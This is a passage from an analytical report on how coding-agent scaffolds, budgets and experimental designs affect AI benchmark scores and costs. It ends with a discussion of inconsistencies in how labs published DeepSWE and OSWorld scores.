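Changing the scaffold changed about as many individual outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold. Each changed the result on a median of 13% of the hard tasks, while changing the model changed 26%. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han repeated the runs to check whether the same scaffold would again solve tasks that another failed. In 12 cases, only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each round. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

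Large changes within one scaffold made little difference to a strong model's score. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in each of three ordinary runs. It solved 36 and 37 in two runs without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 with a release of Claude Code a year older.

Smaller experiments also found few clear differences, but they could have missed moderate ones. Arjmandi compared the model developers' own scaffolds with the vendor-neutral deepagents on 80 private tasks, with two runs per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about the same in both. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents, and the 95% interval for the difference was −4.4 to +6.9 points. The sample deliberately included many tasks on which the two models had different results in their developers' scaffolds, so the averages may not apply to ordinary work.

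Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once in each of three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two. MiniMax scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two, and the interval for that 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points.

*HarnessTax* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, paired each of seven models with three scaffolds, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that the researchers used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and ran each task three times. Comparing each pair of scaffolds for every model and benchmark gives 42 comparisons. According to Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, none showed a significant difference in quality. Because each comparison used only 30 tasks,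 this result is weaker evidence that the scaffolds perform equally well than Liu and Han's intervals are.

A small experiment can also make an uncertain gap look large. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* tested Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine scaffolds and reported pass rates from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration had 30 of the 360 attempts, so the best and worst differ by only five successes. If every configuration attempted the same 30 tasks once each, that gap could not be significant under McNemar's test, whichever tasks each one passed.

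### Similar scores at different costs

The last column is the cost with the most expensive scaffold divided by the cost with the cheapest. These ratios are only roughly comparable across studies because studies measure cost differently.

| Study | Model | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks | Price per solved task | 1.1 |
| Liu and Han | GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks | Price per solved task | 3.2 |
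| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | Price per solved task | 1.2 |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | Price per solved task | 1.3–1.6 |
| *HarnessTax* | Seven models | Price per attempt | 1.1–5.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three models | Price per solved task | 3.3–8 |
| Runta | Kimi K3 | Median price per successful task | 4.7 |
| Vats and Golev | Two models | Tokens per solved task | 41–42 |

More expensive scaffolds often did not score measurably higher. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could easily be chance. In Zheng and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the more expensive scaffold did resolve more tasks. Hermes Agent resolved 81.7% at about 13 cents per solved task, while GenericAgent resolved 71.5% at about 5 cents.

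The scaffold affects cost through the fixed text it sends with every call, the amount it adds to the history each turn, and the number of turns. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured the fixed text. Claude Code sends a 4,100-token system prompt and 8,700 tokens of definitions for 18 tools. Codex sends a 6,100-token prompt and 5,300 tokens of definitions for 21 tools. A minimal scaffold with only a shell uses 240 tokens for its tool definition.

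Fixed text matters because the scaffold sends it again at every turn, along with the earlier conversation. If the fixed text has P tokens and each turn adds g tokens to the history, the total input over n turns is roughly

input = n × P + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so a scaffold with a short prompt can still use more tokens if it takes more turns. This happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Liu and Han's hard tasks. Claude Code averaged 104 turns, with about 16,600 tokens of fixed text and 1,308 new tokens per turn, so the formula gives about 8.7 million tokens. mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 turns, with about 800 tokens of fixed text and 1,037 new tokens per turn, which gives about 10.4 million. The formula ignores compaction and differences in length between runs, but it correctly predicts which scaffold used more tokens. mini-SWE-agent also cost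 slightly more, at 1.02 yuan per attempt compared with 0.98.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two scaffolds took similar numbers of turns, so the size of each call mattered more. Claude Code used about 2.9 million more input tokens per task than mini-SWE-agent. The fixed text repeated on every turn accounts for about 1.4 million of these. Most of the rest came from a longer history, which Liu and Han infer included the model's earlier reasoning.

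The fortyfold difference in the table is probably an artefact of how the scaffolds count tokens. Vats and Golev's figures for Qwen 3.6 Plus in Goose work out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn, which is too few for an agent that resends its instructions and conversation every turn. Goose reports a single total that may leave out repeated or cached text, while the totals for OpenCode and OpenHands include cached tokens. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference on general office and software tasks, where OpenCode used 331,000 tokens per task and Goose used 249,000, although Goose cost slightly more.

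Some of the other cost ratios are uncertain too. In Arjmandi's study, 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record. Depending on which scaffold those runs belonged to and what they cost, deepagents could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own scaffold. Runta's ratio is 17 instead of 4.7 when measured by median cost per task. Cost differences of two or three times are well supported for some models, but they are not a fixed property of a scaffold.

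### Why the estimates disagree

A scaffold can add little to a score that is already near 100%. If a scaffold doubles the odds of success, a score of 50% rises to 67%, but a score of 96% rises only to 98%. Dan and colleagues' results on the 51 hardest tasks provide direct evidence of this. Kimi K3 solved 45 of these tasks in OpenCode and 41 in Pi, a gap of 7.8 points compared with 1.7 on the full set. Inkling's gap grew from 7.5 to 21.6 points. But GLM-5.3's results in the two scaffolds still differed by only one task.

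Ceiling effects do not explain all the small differences between scaffolds. Liu and Han's hard tasks, Arjmandi's private tasks and Terminal-Bench Pro all had many scores around 50% or lower, yet most comparisons on them showed no clear advantage for either scaffold.

Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold because they can work around poor tools. Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, running each combination once. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Scores bunching near the maximum cannot explain this pattern, since even the best average was 73.1 out of 100.

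This is a correlation across ten models, and it depends on how the tasks are scored. Yao and colleagues give partial credit for finished parts of a task. When they counted only tasks with full credit, scores varied between scaffolds by 9.1 points for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests agents on a series of requests in the same repository, also found the largest effect with a weaker model. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in Codex and OpenHands, though not always in Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash scored clearly lower in all three scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent, with the largest drop, 29 points, in Codex. Yet in Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash's average scores varied by less than 6 points between scaffolds. Model strength therefore explains at most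 part of the effect, and the type of task and the particular scaffold also matter.

The evidence is most direct for faults in the connection between model, scaffold and benchmark, because researchers can repair a fault and test again. Of the faults described earlier, the bare OpenClaw adapter lowered a score by 52 points, and the cut-off responses probably account for part of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. When Liu and Han left out the tasks on which either scaffold in a comparison had hit a limit, OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. These drops probably overstate the effect of the cut-offs, because the excluded tasks include many that OpenCode failed.

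Incompatible tools may also explain the 39-point gap in Harness-Bench. Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, but 58.3 to 65.1 in the other five scaffolds. Zheng and colleagues gave every scaffold a full adapter, so the bare adapter's problem does not explain their 24-point gap. They do not establish why GenericAgent scored so low.

Chance variation between single runs explains some of the moderate gaps but not the largest ones. In Liu and Han's first round with the model HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved 26 of the 45 hard tasks and OpenCode solved 21, a gap of 11 percentage points. In the second round, all three scaffolds solved 24. On DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, Claude Code came first in one round and last in the next. Zheng and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, so their gaps are much less likely to be due to chance.

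The most likely explanation for the 29.8-point range among public submissions is that more than the scaffold changed. The submissions differed in date and possibly in model version and number of attempts, and the teams put different amounts of work into them. Repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold labels are direct evidence of this, because scores within the five such groups still differed by a median of 5.4 points and by as much as 23.2. The median range between scaffolds running the same model was larger, at 15.6 points. But a range tends to grow with the number of entries, and some models had as many as nine scaffolds, so comparing the two medians is not a fair way to measure how much the scaffold added.

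The studies also disagree partly because they compared different scaffolds. Popular coding scaffolds have had many users to expose their faults, and capable models can do most of their work through a shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found, according to Liu and Han, that such models do as well with a shell alone as with more tools, and at lower cost. A comparison will find larger effects if it includes an experimental scaffold, or one that handles a small context window badly, as in Lewis's experiment.

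### The advantage of a native scaffold

Developers can train a model on their own scaffold's tools and adjust the scaffold to the model, so the two seem likely to work best together. Some results appear to support this. Claude and Gemini models wrote tests more successfully in their native scaffolds than in SWE-agent, and CAIS found that GPT models did better in Codex than in Terminus-2. Yao and colleagues also cite AgencyBench, on which proprietary models performed best with their developers' own tools.

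A model's higher score in its native scaffold does not by itself show a special fit, because that scaffold may be better for every model. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, Claude Code gave the highest solve rate for every model in the scaffold comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max. A scaffold has a native advantage in the strict sense only if its lead over rival scaffolds is larger with its own company's models than with other companies' models.

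In Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek Harness was furthest behind other scaffolds when it ran DeepSeek's own model. It scored 2.8 points below the average of Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and nanobot with that model, compared with 1.6 points below with GLM 5.1 and 1.8 below with Qwen 3.6-flash. In Liu and Han's experiment, DeepSeek's command-line scaffold solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the other three scaffolds solved between 19 and 23.

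In Harness-Bench, the rank of Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the company's models depended on the type of task. On the 274 general tasks, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven scaffolds with each of the three GPT-5.6 models, but first with both DeepSeek models. On 26 tasks that involved images or other non-text material, it ranked first with two of the GPT models and second with the third, but last with Kimi K3 and Gemma-4-31B. The results on these 26 tasks suggest that OpenAI's models benefit from the company's own scaffold, but 26 tasks with one run each are too few to establish this. Codex may also have had trouble passing images to the other companies' models.

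Claude Opus 5.5 had at most a small advantage in Claude Code. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, it solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not significant after correction. Kimi K3 did not benefit noticeably from Kimi Code either. In Runta's test, it passed 56.7% of attempts with Kimi Code, near the middle of the 12 configurations, and did best with Codex.

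Arjmandi's averages also show no clear advantage for native scaffolds, but the average for Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points below deepagents on 61 repository tasks (95% interval −17.2 to −0.8) and 23.7 points above it on 19 programming-contest problems (+2.6 to +44.7). Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and the contest group is small, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. GPT-5.5 showed no such split, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

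These results do not support a general rule that a model scores best in its developer's scaffold. Any benefit from using that scaffold seems to depend on the model and the type of work, and buyers can look for it by testing several scaffolds on their own tasks. To estimate the benefit of such a search, Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared the results on new tasks with those of a single scaffold for all models. Choosing a scaffold for each model raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points.

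## Experimental designs for a fair comparison

Models and scaffolds interact, so what a comparison can show depends on which pairs the evaluator runs. Evaluators mostly use four designs. For each design, the table shows what could cause two scores to differ, using the terms of the formula in the first section: α for the model, β for the scaffold and γ for how well the two suit each other. Noise affects the scores in all four designs.

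| Design | Fixed | Varied | Possible causes of a difference | Full runs needed for 3 models or 3 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold | Scaffold | Model | α, γ | 3 |
| Native or best-tuned scaffolds | Tasks and rules | Model and scaffold together | α, β, γ | 3, plus tuning |
| One model in many scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | β, γ | 3 |
| Full crossed design | Tasks and rules | Model and scaffold separately | α, β, γ, which can be estimated separately | 9 |

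### One common scaffold

CAIS runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers a terminal and no special tools. This design shows which model does best in that scaffold. It takes little work to maintain, because evaluators need to run a new model only once to compare it with all the earlier ones.

To check its set-up, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex and compared its results with the developers' published scores. The GPT models ran at "xhigh" effort.

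| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2 but trails it by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures. GPT-5.4 leads its mini version by 12.2 points in Terminus-2 but by only 4.0 in Codex, so a Codex user would overestimate the value of the larger model from the Terminus-2 scores. However, comparing Terminus-2 scores with the developers' figures doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Even in Codex, CAIS scored GPT-5.4 three points lower than OpenAI did, and CAIS had closed leaks that other evaluators may have left open.

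Epoch AI tries to make its common scaffold suit more models. According to its SWE-bench Verified page, the scaffold offers a shell, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, because many developers have adopted these tools. That should reduce the disadvantage for models trained on either company's tools, but perhaps not for other models.

Revising a common scaffold makes the old scores obsolete, and re-running every model is expensive. After its February 2026 upgrade, Epoch AI re-evaluated only key models, and its default chart now leaves out all earlier results. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in the upgraded scaffold, still 8.3 points below the 76.3% that OpenAI had published. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't state how much the upgrade raised scores.

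The interface a common scaffold uses to call a model can also put that model at a disadvantage. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that many evaluators use OpenAI's older Chat Completions format because nearly every provider accepts it. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface, and MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on a customer service benchmark with its own interface. Both companies have an interest in high scores, but evaluators can easily check these figures by running the same model through both interfaces.

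### Native or best-tuned scaffolds

Terminal-Bench lists each result by both model and agent tool because, as Epoch AI explains, the agent tool can affect performance. The list is therefore more useful for someone buying a coding agent than for someone ranking models.

Epoch AI's leaderboard keeps only the highest-scoring model-scaffold pair for each model. This reasonably estimates what the model can do in a good scaffold, but it favours models with many submissions, because the highest score is partly luck. If a model has five equally good submissions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest will be about 1.7 points above their true average, on average. A model with a single submission doesn't get this advantage.

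The benchmark runs cost about as much as in the first design. Tuning can cost more than the runs, but published tables rarely include it. One team may adjust its prompts for weeks while another uses the default settings, and a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from tuning.

Skipping the search for a better scaffold can also mislead. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), the best score with the leaderboard's original scaffold, CORE-Agent, is 51.1%, for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code, and 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand. They found that Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and declared the benchmark solved. If they had used only CORE-Agent, they might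 have concluded that current models were still far from solving it.

### One model in many scaffolds

To compare scaffolds, an evaluator fixes the model and changes the software around it. Some of that software belongs to the test rather than the scaffold, so the evaluator first has to decide which parts are which. In Claw-SWE-Bench, Zheng and colleagues fixed the task prompt, the container, the deadline and the method of collecting patches. They let each scaffold keep its own system prompt, tool definitions, memory and stopping rule, because a comparison of scaffolds should measure these differences.

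The cost depends mostly on the model. One run of all seven scaffolds on the 350 tasks cost $329 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $2,432 with GLM 5.1. Evaluators may therefore prefer a cheap model, but the results may not hold for the model they plan to use. For example, nanobot's rank changed between models.

### A full crossed design

A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold, so it can show whether the best scaffold depends on the model. It answers all three questions (which model, which scaffold and which system) but needs many more runs. At the listed prices, Zheng and colleagues' 22,050 attempts cost about $10,000, or 46 cents each.

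Such designs used to be rare. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine models and nine benchmarks in programming and other fields. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold. They ran 21,730 attempts themselves, at a cost of about $40,000, but used only one or two scaffolds per benchmark. Their results can therefore separate the effects of model and scaffold only on the benchmarks with two. HAL has since stopped adding models while its team studies the reliability of agents.

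Averages from a crossed design depend on which models and scaffolds the evaluator includes. A model's average over seven scaffolds gives a rarely used scaffold the same weight as a popular one, so adding a scaffold that suits one model badly can change the ranking. Readers can avoid this problem by comparing individual model-scaffold pairs, but 21 pairs allow 210 comparisons, and about ten of those would appear significant at the 5% level by chance even if all 21 systems were equally good.

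A smaller task set makes the design affordable. Zheng and colleagues selected 80 of their 350 tasks to match the full set's success rates, rankings and costs, which cut the cost of a run by about three-quarters. Six pairs not used in the selection scored within 1.7 points of their full-set scores, and their ranking did not change. The close match for the 21 pairs used in the selection is weak evidence, because the tasks were chosen to produce it. The subset suits debugging and rough comparisons, but each task is worth 1.25 points, so it cannot reliably separate systems with similar scores.

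### Common or best-tuned scaffolds

The main dispute is over whether to compare models with the first design or the second. Supporters of a common scaffold argue that it prevents engineering effort from being mistaken for model ability. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Vals AI gives models only a shell so that the result depends on the model rather than the scaffold. Outsiders can also run a simple common scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the SWE-bench team's "Bash Only" results because the AI companies had not produced the scores.

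But a common scaffold can still suit one model better than another. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In its standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this set-up had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. One of the two settings keeps the model's reasoning between steps, and the other compacts long conversations.

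The benchmark's organiser now publishes results from both set-ups. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra trails Fable 5.2 by 10.9 points in the standard set-up. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score would instead put Astra 18.8 points ahead. The adapted set-up reduces Astra's lead over Gemini from 20.5 points to 2.5, partly because neither model has much room left to improve.

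A larger budget does not explain such gains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort of 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 in the standard set-up and 98.6% at $17,332 in the adapted one. The model did better for less money, probably because it did not have to reconstruct its earlier reasoning.

Supporters of best-tuned scaffolds can point to results like these. People who use a model seriously will switch on the features its developer provides, and a test without them may greatly underestimate what the model can do. This matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model has a capability at all, for example to prepare for misuse.

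Tuning has no natural end, so a company with more engineers can keep improving its scaffold and make its model appear better. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, suggested limiting tuning to general-purpose settings that are available to all users and "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but accepts it if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

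This is a good rule for coding benchmarks too. It would allow a model's usual editing tool, its own interface and its standard form of compaction, but exclude prompts written for SWE-bench. The rule does not equalise effort between teams, so an evaluator who allows further tuning should also give every team the same number of trial runs on separate tasks. Publishing both results, as ARC Prize does, costs about twice as much, but it shows whether a ranking depends on the set-up. If model A leads in both the common scaffold and the adapted ones, the claim that it is better is much stronger. If the order changes, as it did for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the evaluator should say which model is better in each set-up and not name an overall winner.

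### Equal budgets

Every design needs a rule for how much each system may spend on a task. Evaluators can set equal limits on time, tokens or money, and each type of limit favours different systems.

An equal time limit suits a comparison meant for users who are waiting for an answer, but the results also depend on the speed of the provider's servers. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the average task took 492 seconds in Hermes Agent and 1,577 seconds in DeepSeek Harness, including waiting time for the remote model. The one-hour limit on both systems therefore left DeepSeek Harness much less spare time. The researchers also set a limit of 300 turns, but only in scaffolds that support a turn limit.

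Giving every agent the same token limit removes the effect of server speed. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million uncached tokens per task, plus 20 million tokens read from the cache. Its scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain after each turn, and Epoch AI grades the existing work if the model exceeds the limit. Models reach the limit only in unusual cases, such as when they are stuck in a loop, so it rarely determines a score. A token limit also requires accurate counting, and in February 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had miscounted the reasoning tokens of Google's models. Even with the same token limit, a large model can use more computation than a small one because it does more work per token.

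An equal spending limit for each agent suits a comparison of products because it is closest to the decision customers face, but the evaluator has to publish a dated price list with the results. A generous token limit is usually better for comparing models.

### Success against cost

A comparison at a single spending limit shows how the systems rank at that limit, and the order may be different at another. Higher spending can also make a scaffold's design seem better than it is. Princeton University's *AI Agents That Matter* found that simply calling a model several times could beat complex agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at much lower cost. A table that reported only success rates and left out the simple method would have hidden this.

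A chart of success against cost shows which systems are worth considering. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on one. These are four of Zheng and colleagues' 21 systems:

| System | Resolve rate | Cost of 350 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in GenericAgent | 71.5% | $12 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Hermes Agent | 81.7% | $36 |
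| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in OpenClaw | 79.8% | $50 |
| GLM 5.1 in Hermes Agent | 73.1% | $389 |

The first two are on the frontier. Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a higher success rate and a lower cost than both of the others. The version of GenericAgent tuned by Meta-Harness is also on the published frontier, with a 74.9% success rate for $13, but it should not count because its developers tuned it on the test tasks.

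The frontier also shows how much it costs to solve more tasks. GenericAgent costs about 5 cents per solved task. Hermes Agent costs $24 more in total and solves about 36 more tasks, or 67 cents for each additional one. That is still cheap if the alternative is an engineer's time, so most companies would be making a mistake if they chose the agent with the lowest cost per solved task.

Evaluators can extend each point into a curve by running a system at several effort levels. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) adds such curves for the top models on a coding benchmark from the company Snorkel. The lower levels are worth running because Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons.

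### A worked plan for two agents

Suppose a company uses agent P, which is model A in scaffold X, and is considering agent Q, which is model B in scaffold Y. It mainly wants to know whether Q solves more of its programming tasks at an acceptable cost. Before the test, it decides that a difference of less than 5 points would not justify switching.

The company can answer its main question by running only P and Q. It also wants to know whether it could keep scaffold X and change only the model, so it adds B in X and A in Y, which completes a small crossed design. It specifies in advance that P against Q is the main comparison and treats the others as supporting evidence.

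**Tasks and repeats.** The company collects 360 bugs that its engineers have already fixed in private code, and checks that the tests accept any correct solution. Another 20 bugs serve for debugging the adapters and don't count towards the result. To decide how often to repeat each task, the company estimates the smallest difference that it would have an 80% chance of detecting:

difference ≈ 2.8 × √[(q − f + f/r) / N]

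Here N is the number of tasks and r is the number of runs per task. Single runs of the two agents disagree on a share q of the tasks, and two runs of the same agent disagree on a share f. The company assumes that q is 20% and f is 13%. With 360 tasks and one run per task, it could detect a difference as small as 6.6 points. Three runs per task would lower this to 5.0 points, and even unlimited runs would lower it only to 3.9. About 630 tasks with one run each would also detect a 5.0-point difference, with fewer attempts than 360 tasks with three runs each, but preparing good tasks takes time.

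The four pairs need 4,320 attempts. That would cost about $2,000 at Zheng and colleagues' average cost per attempt, or $8,000 at Kapoor and colleagues'. Running only P and Q would cost half as much.

**Network rule.** The company uses the locked protocol because the later history of its repositories contains the fixes. If its developers rely heavily on online documentation, it can add a separate round with web access, but it keeps the two sets of scores separate.

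**Limits and settings.** Each attempt has a limit of $5 and four hours, and the company grades whatever patch exists when either limit is reached. It uses the 20 practice tasks to check that these limits and the memory allowance rarely stop a run. It fixes the model versions, effort levels and scaffold versions, then alternates between the agents so that a change at a provider is less likely to affect only one of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice, and that services which pass requests to several providers may supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

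The company fixes its test in advance. For each task, it subtracts P's success rate over three runs from Q's, then averages these differences across tasks. It calculates a 95% interval by resampling whole tasks, because three runs of one task are not independent evidence. If a task turns out to be faulty, the company removes it for every agent, without checking which agent benefits.

The company also writes down how it will act on the result. If the whole interval is above zero, it will consider Q better and check whether the likely gain is worth the price. If the whole interval is between −5 and +5, it will treat the agents as equal and choose the cheaper one. Otherwise it will stay with P or collect more tasks.

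With the assumed rates of disagreement, the interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured lead. If Q led by 6 points, the interval would be 2.5 to 9.5, so the company could conclude that Q is better, although the true gain could still be below the 5 points it wanted. If Q led by 1 point, the interval would be −2.5 to +4.5, which excludes a 5-point gain, so the company would choose on cost. If Q led by 3 points, the interval would be −0.5 to +6.5, and the company could not tell whether Q is better or whether the gain reaches 5 points.

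If Q wins but model B in scaffold X does about as well, the company can keep its scaffold and change only the model. The interaction between model and scaffold is harder to measure because it combines four noisy scores. This experiment would reliably detect only an interaction of about 7 points or more.

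## What a published score should disclose

In the first days of September 2026, four companies launched new models and published their scores on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source repositories. Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores do not come from one experiment, so they do not support a ranking of the models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that a reader could still conclude from them that Muse Spark is now the best coding model and that Fable 5.1 is far behind.

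### Where the DeepSWE scores came from

Datacurve's public leaderboard comes closest to a common experiment. According to Epoch AI, which republishes its data, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent at a stated effort level, without internet access, and attempts the full task set four times. Timeouts count as failures, but errors by the model's provider do not count.

Meta's comparison came close to this protocol. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), an article on a developer blog, Meta ran Muse Spark in mini-SWE-agent at "max" effort and took rival models' scores from the leaderboard. Muse Spark led Claude Opus 5 by 1.4 points, or less than two tasks, and Meta published no uncertainty interval for Muse Spark's score. Customers could not yet use the "max" setting because Meta was still testing it for safety.

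Google also took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard, as Marie found in Google's methodology notes. OpenAI's score for Astra is identical to the one on Datacurve's leaderboard three weeks later, according to *DeepSWE 1.1* by the score aggregator LLM Reference. The two scores may therefore come from the same runs.

Fable 5.1's score has a different origin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as an average of five trials at maximum effort but does not name the scaffold. OpenAI then listed it beside scores that mostly match the leaderboard. The table compares the DeepSWE rows of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's announcement, as reproduced by the software company Vellum:

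| Model | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 75.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7 | – | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 67.4 |

Rounding probably explains some of the small differences. The leaderboard shows whole percentages, so Meta's 74.0 and 73.0 look like rounded scores with a decimal place added.

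The larger problem is in OpenAI's column, where Fable 5.1 is 6.3 points behind the older Opus 5. LLM Reference also lists a five-trial average of 68.8% that Anthropic published on 24 July. The entry has no model name, but the date suggests Opus 5. If so, Opus 5 scored about 5 points lower in Anthropic's test than on the leaderboard, and Fable 5.1 trails it by only 1.4 points when Anthropic runs both. On CursorBench, where Cursor tested both models in its own scaffold, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 3.4 points.

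### Three scores for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

Sometimes even the tasks differ. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Opus 5's score on it is 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. All four figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Anthropic used the August 2026 release of the tasks, with later repairs by the benchmark's developers and fixes that Anthropic had proposed to the set-up and grading. It warned that the results were "not directly comparable" to those on earlier releases. Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI rejected Anthropic's modified tasks and grading, and used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. It is unclear where Meta's 68.3% comes from, though an earlier release could explain it.

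The gap between Muse Spark and Opus 5 depends on which score is used for Opus 5. In Meta's table, Muse Spark scored 66.9%, 1.4 points behind Opus 5. With Anthropic's score for Opus 5, the gap would be 8.5 points.

Scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, are even further apart. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Muse Spark's 49.6% is slightly below Meta's score for Opus 5 but nearly twice Anthropic's. Marie argues that gaps this large must come partly from differences in the benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budgets or scoring.

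### When copying a score is sound

Copying a published score saves money and avoids relying on a company to set up a competitor's model well, which it has little incentive to do. The copied score should come from the same version of the tasks and grader as the scores it is compared with, and from the same protocol, including scaffold, effort, limits and number of attempts. The table should also give the copied score's source and date.

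Google (2026) met the most important of these conditions in its notes for an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it ran Gemini itself and took the other models' scores from the public leaderboard, but all the scores came from the same scaffold, Terminus 2. For SWE-Bench Pro, however, it ran Gemini in an internal version of its Antigravity scaffold, so outsiders cannot test other models under the same conditions.

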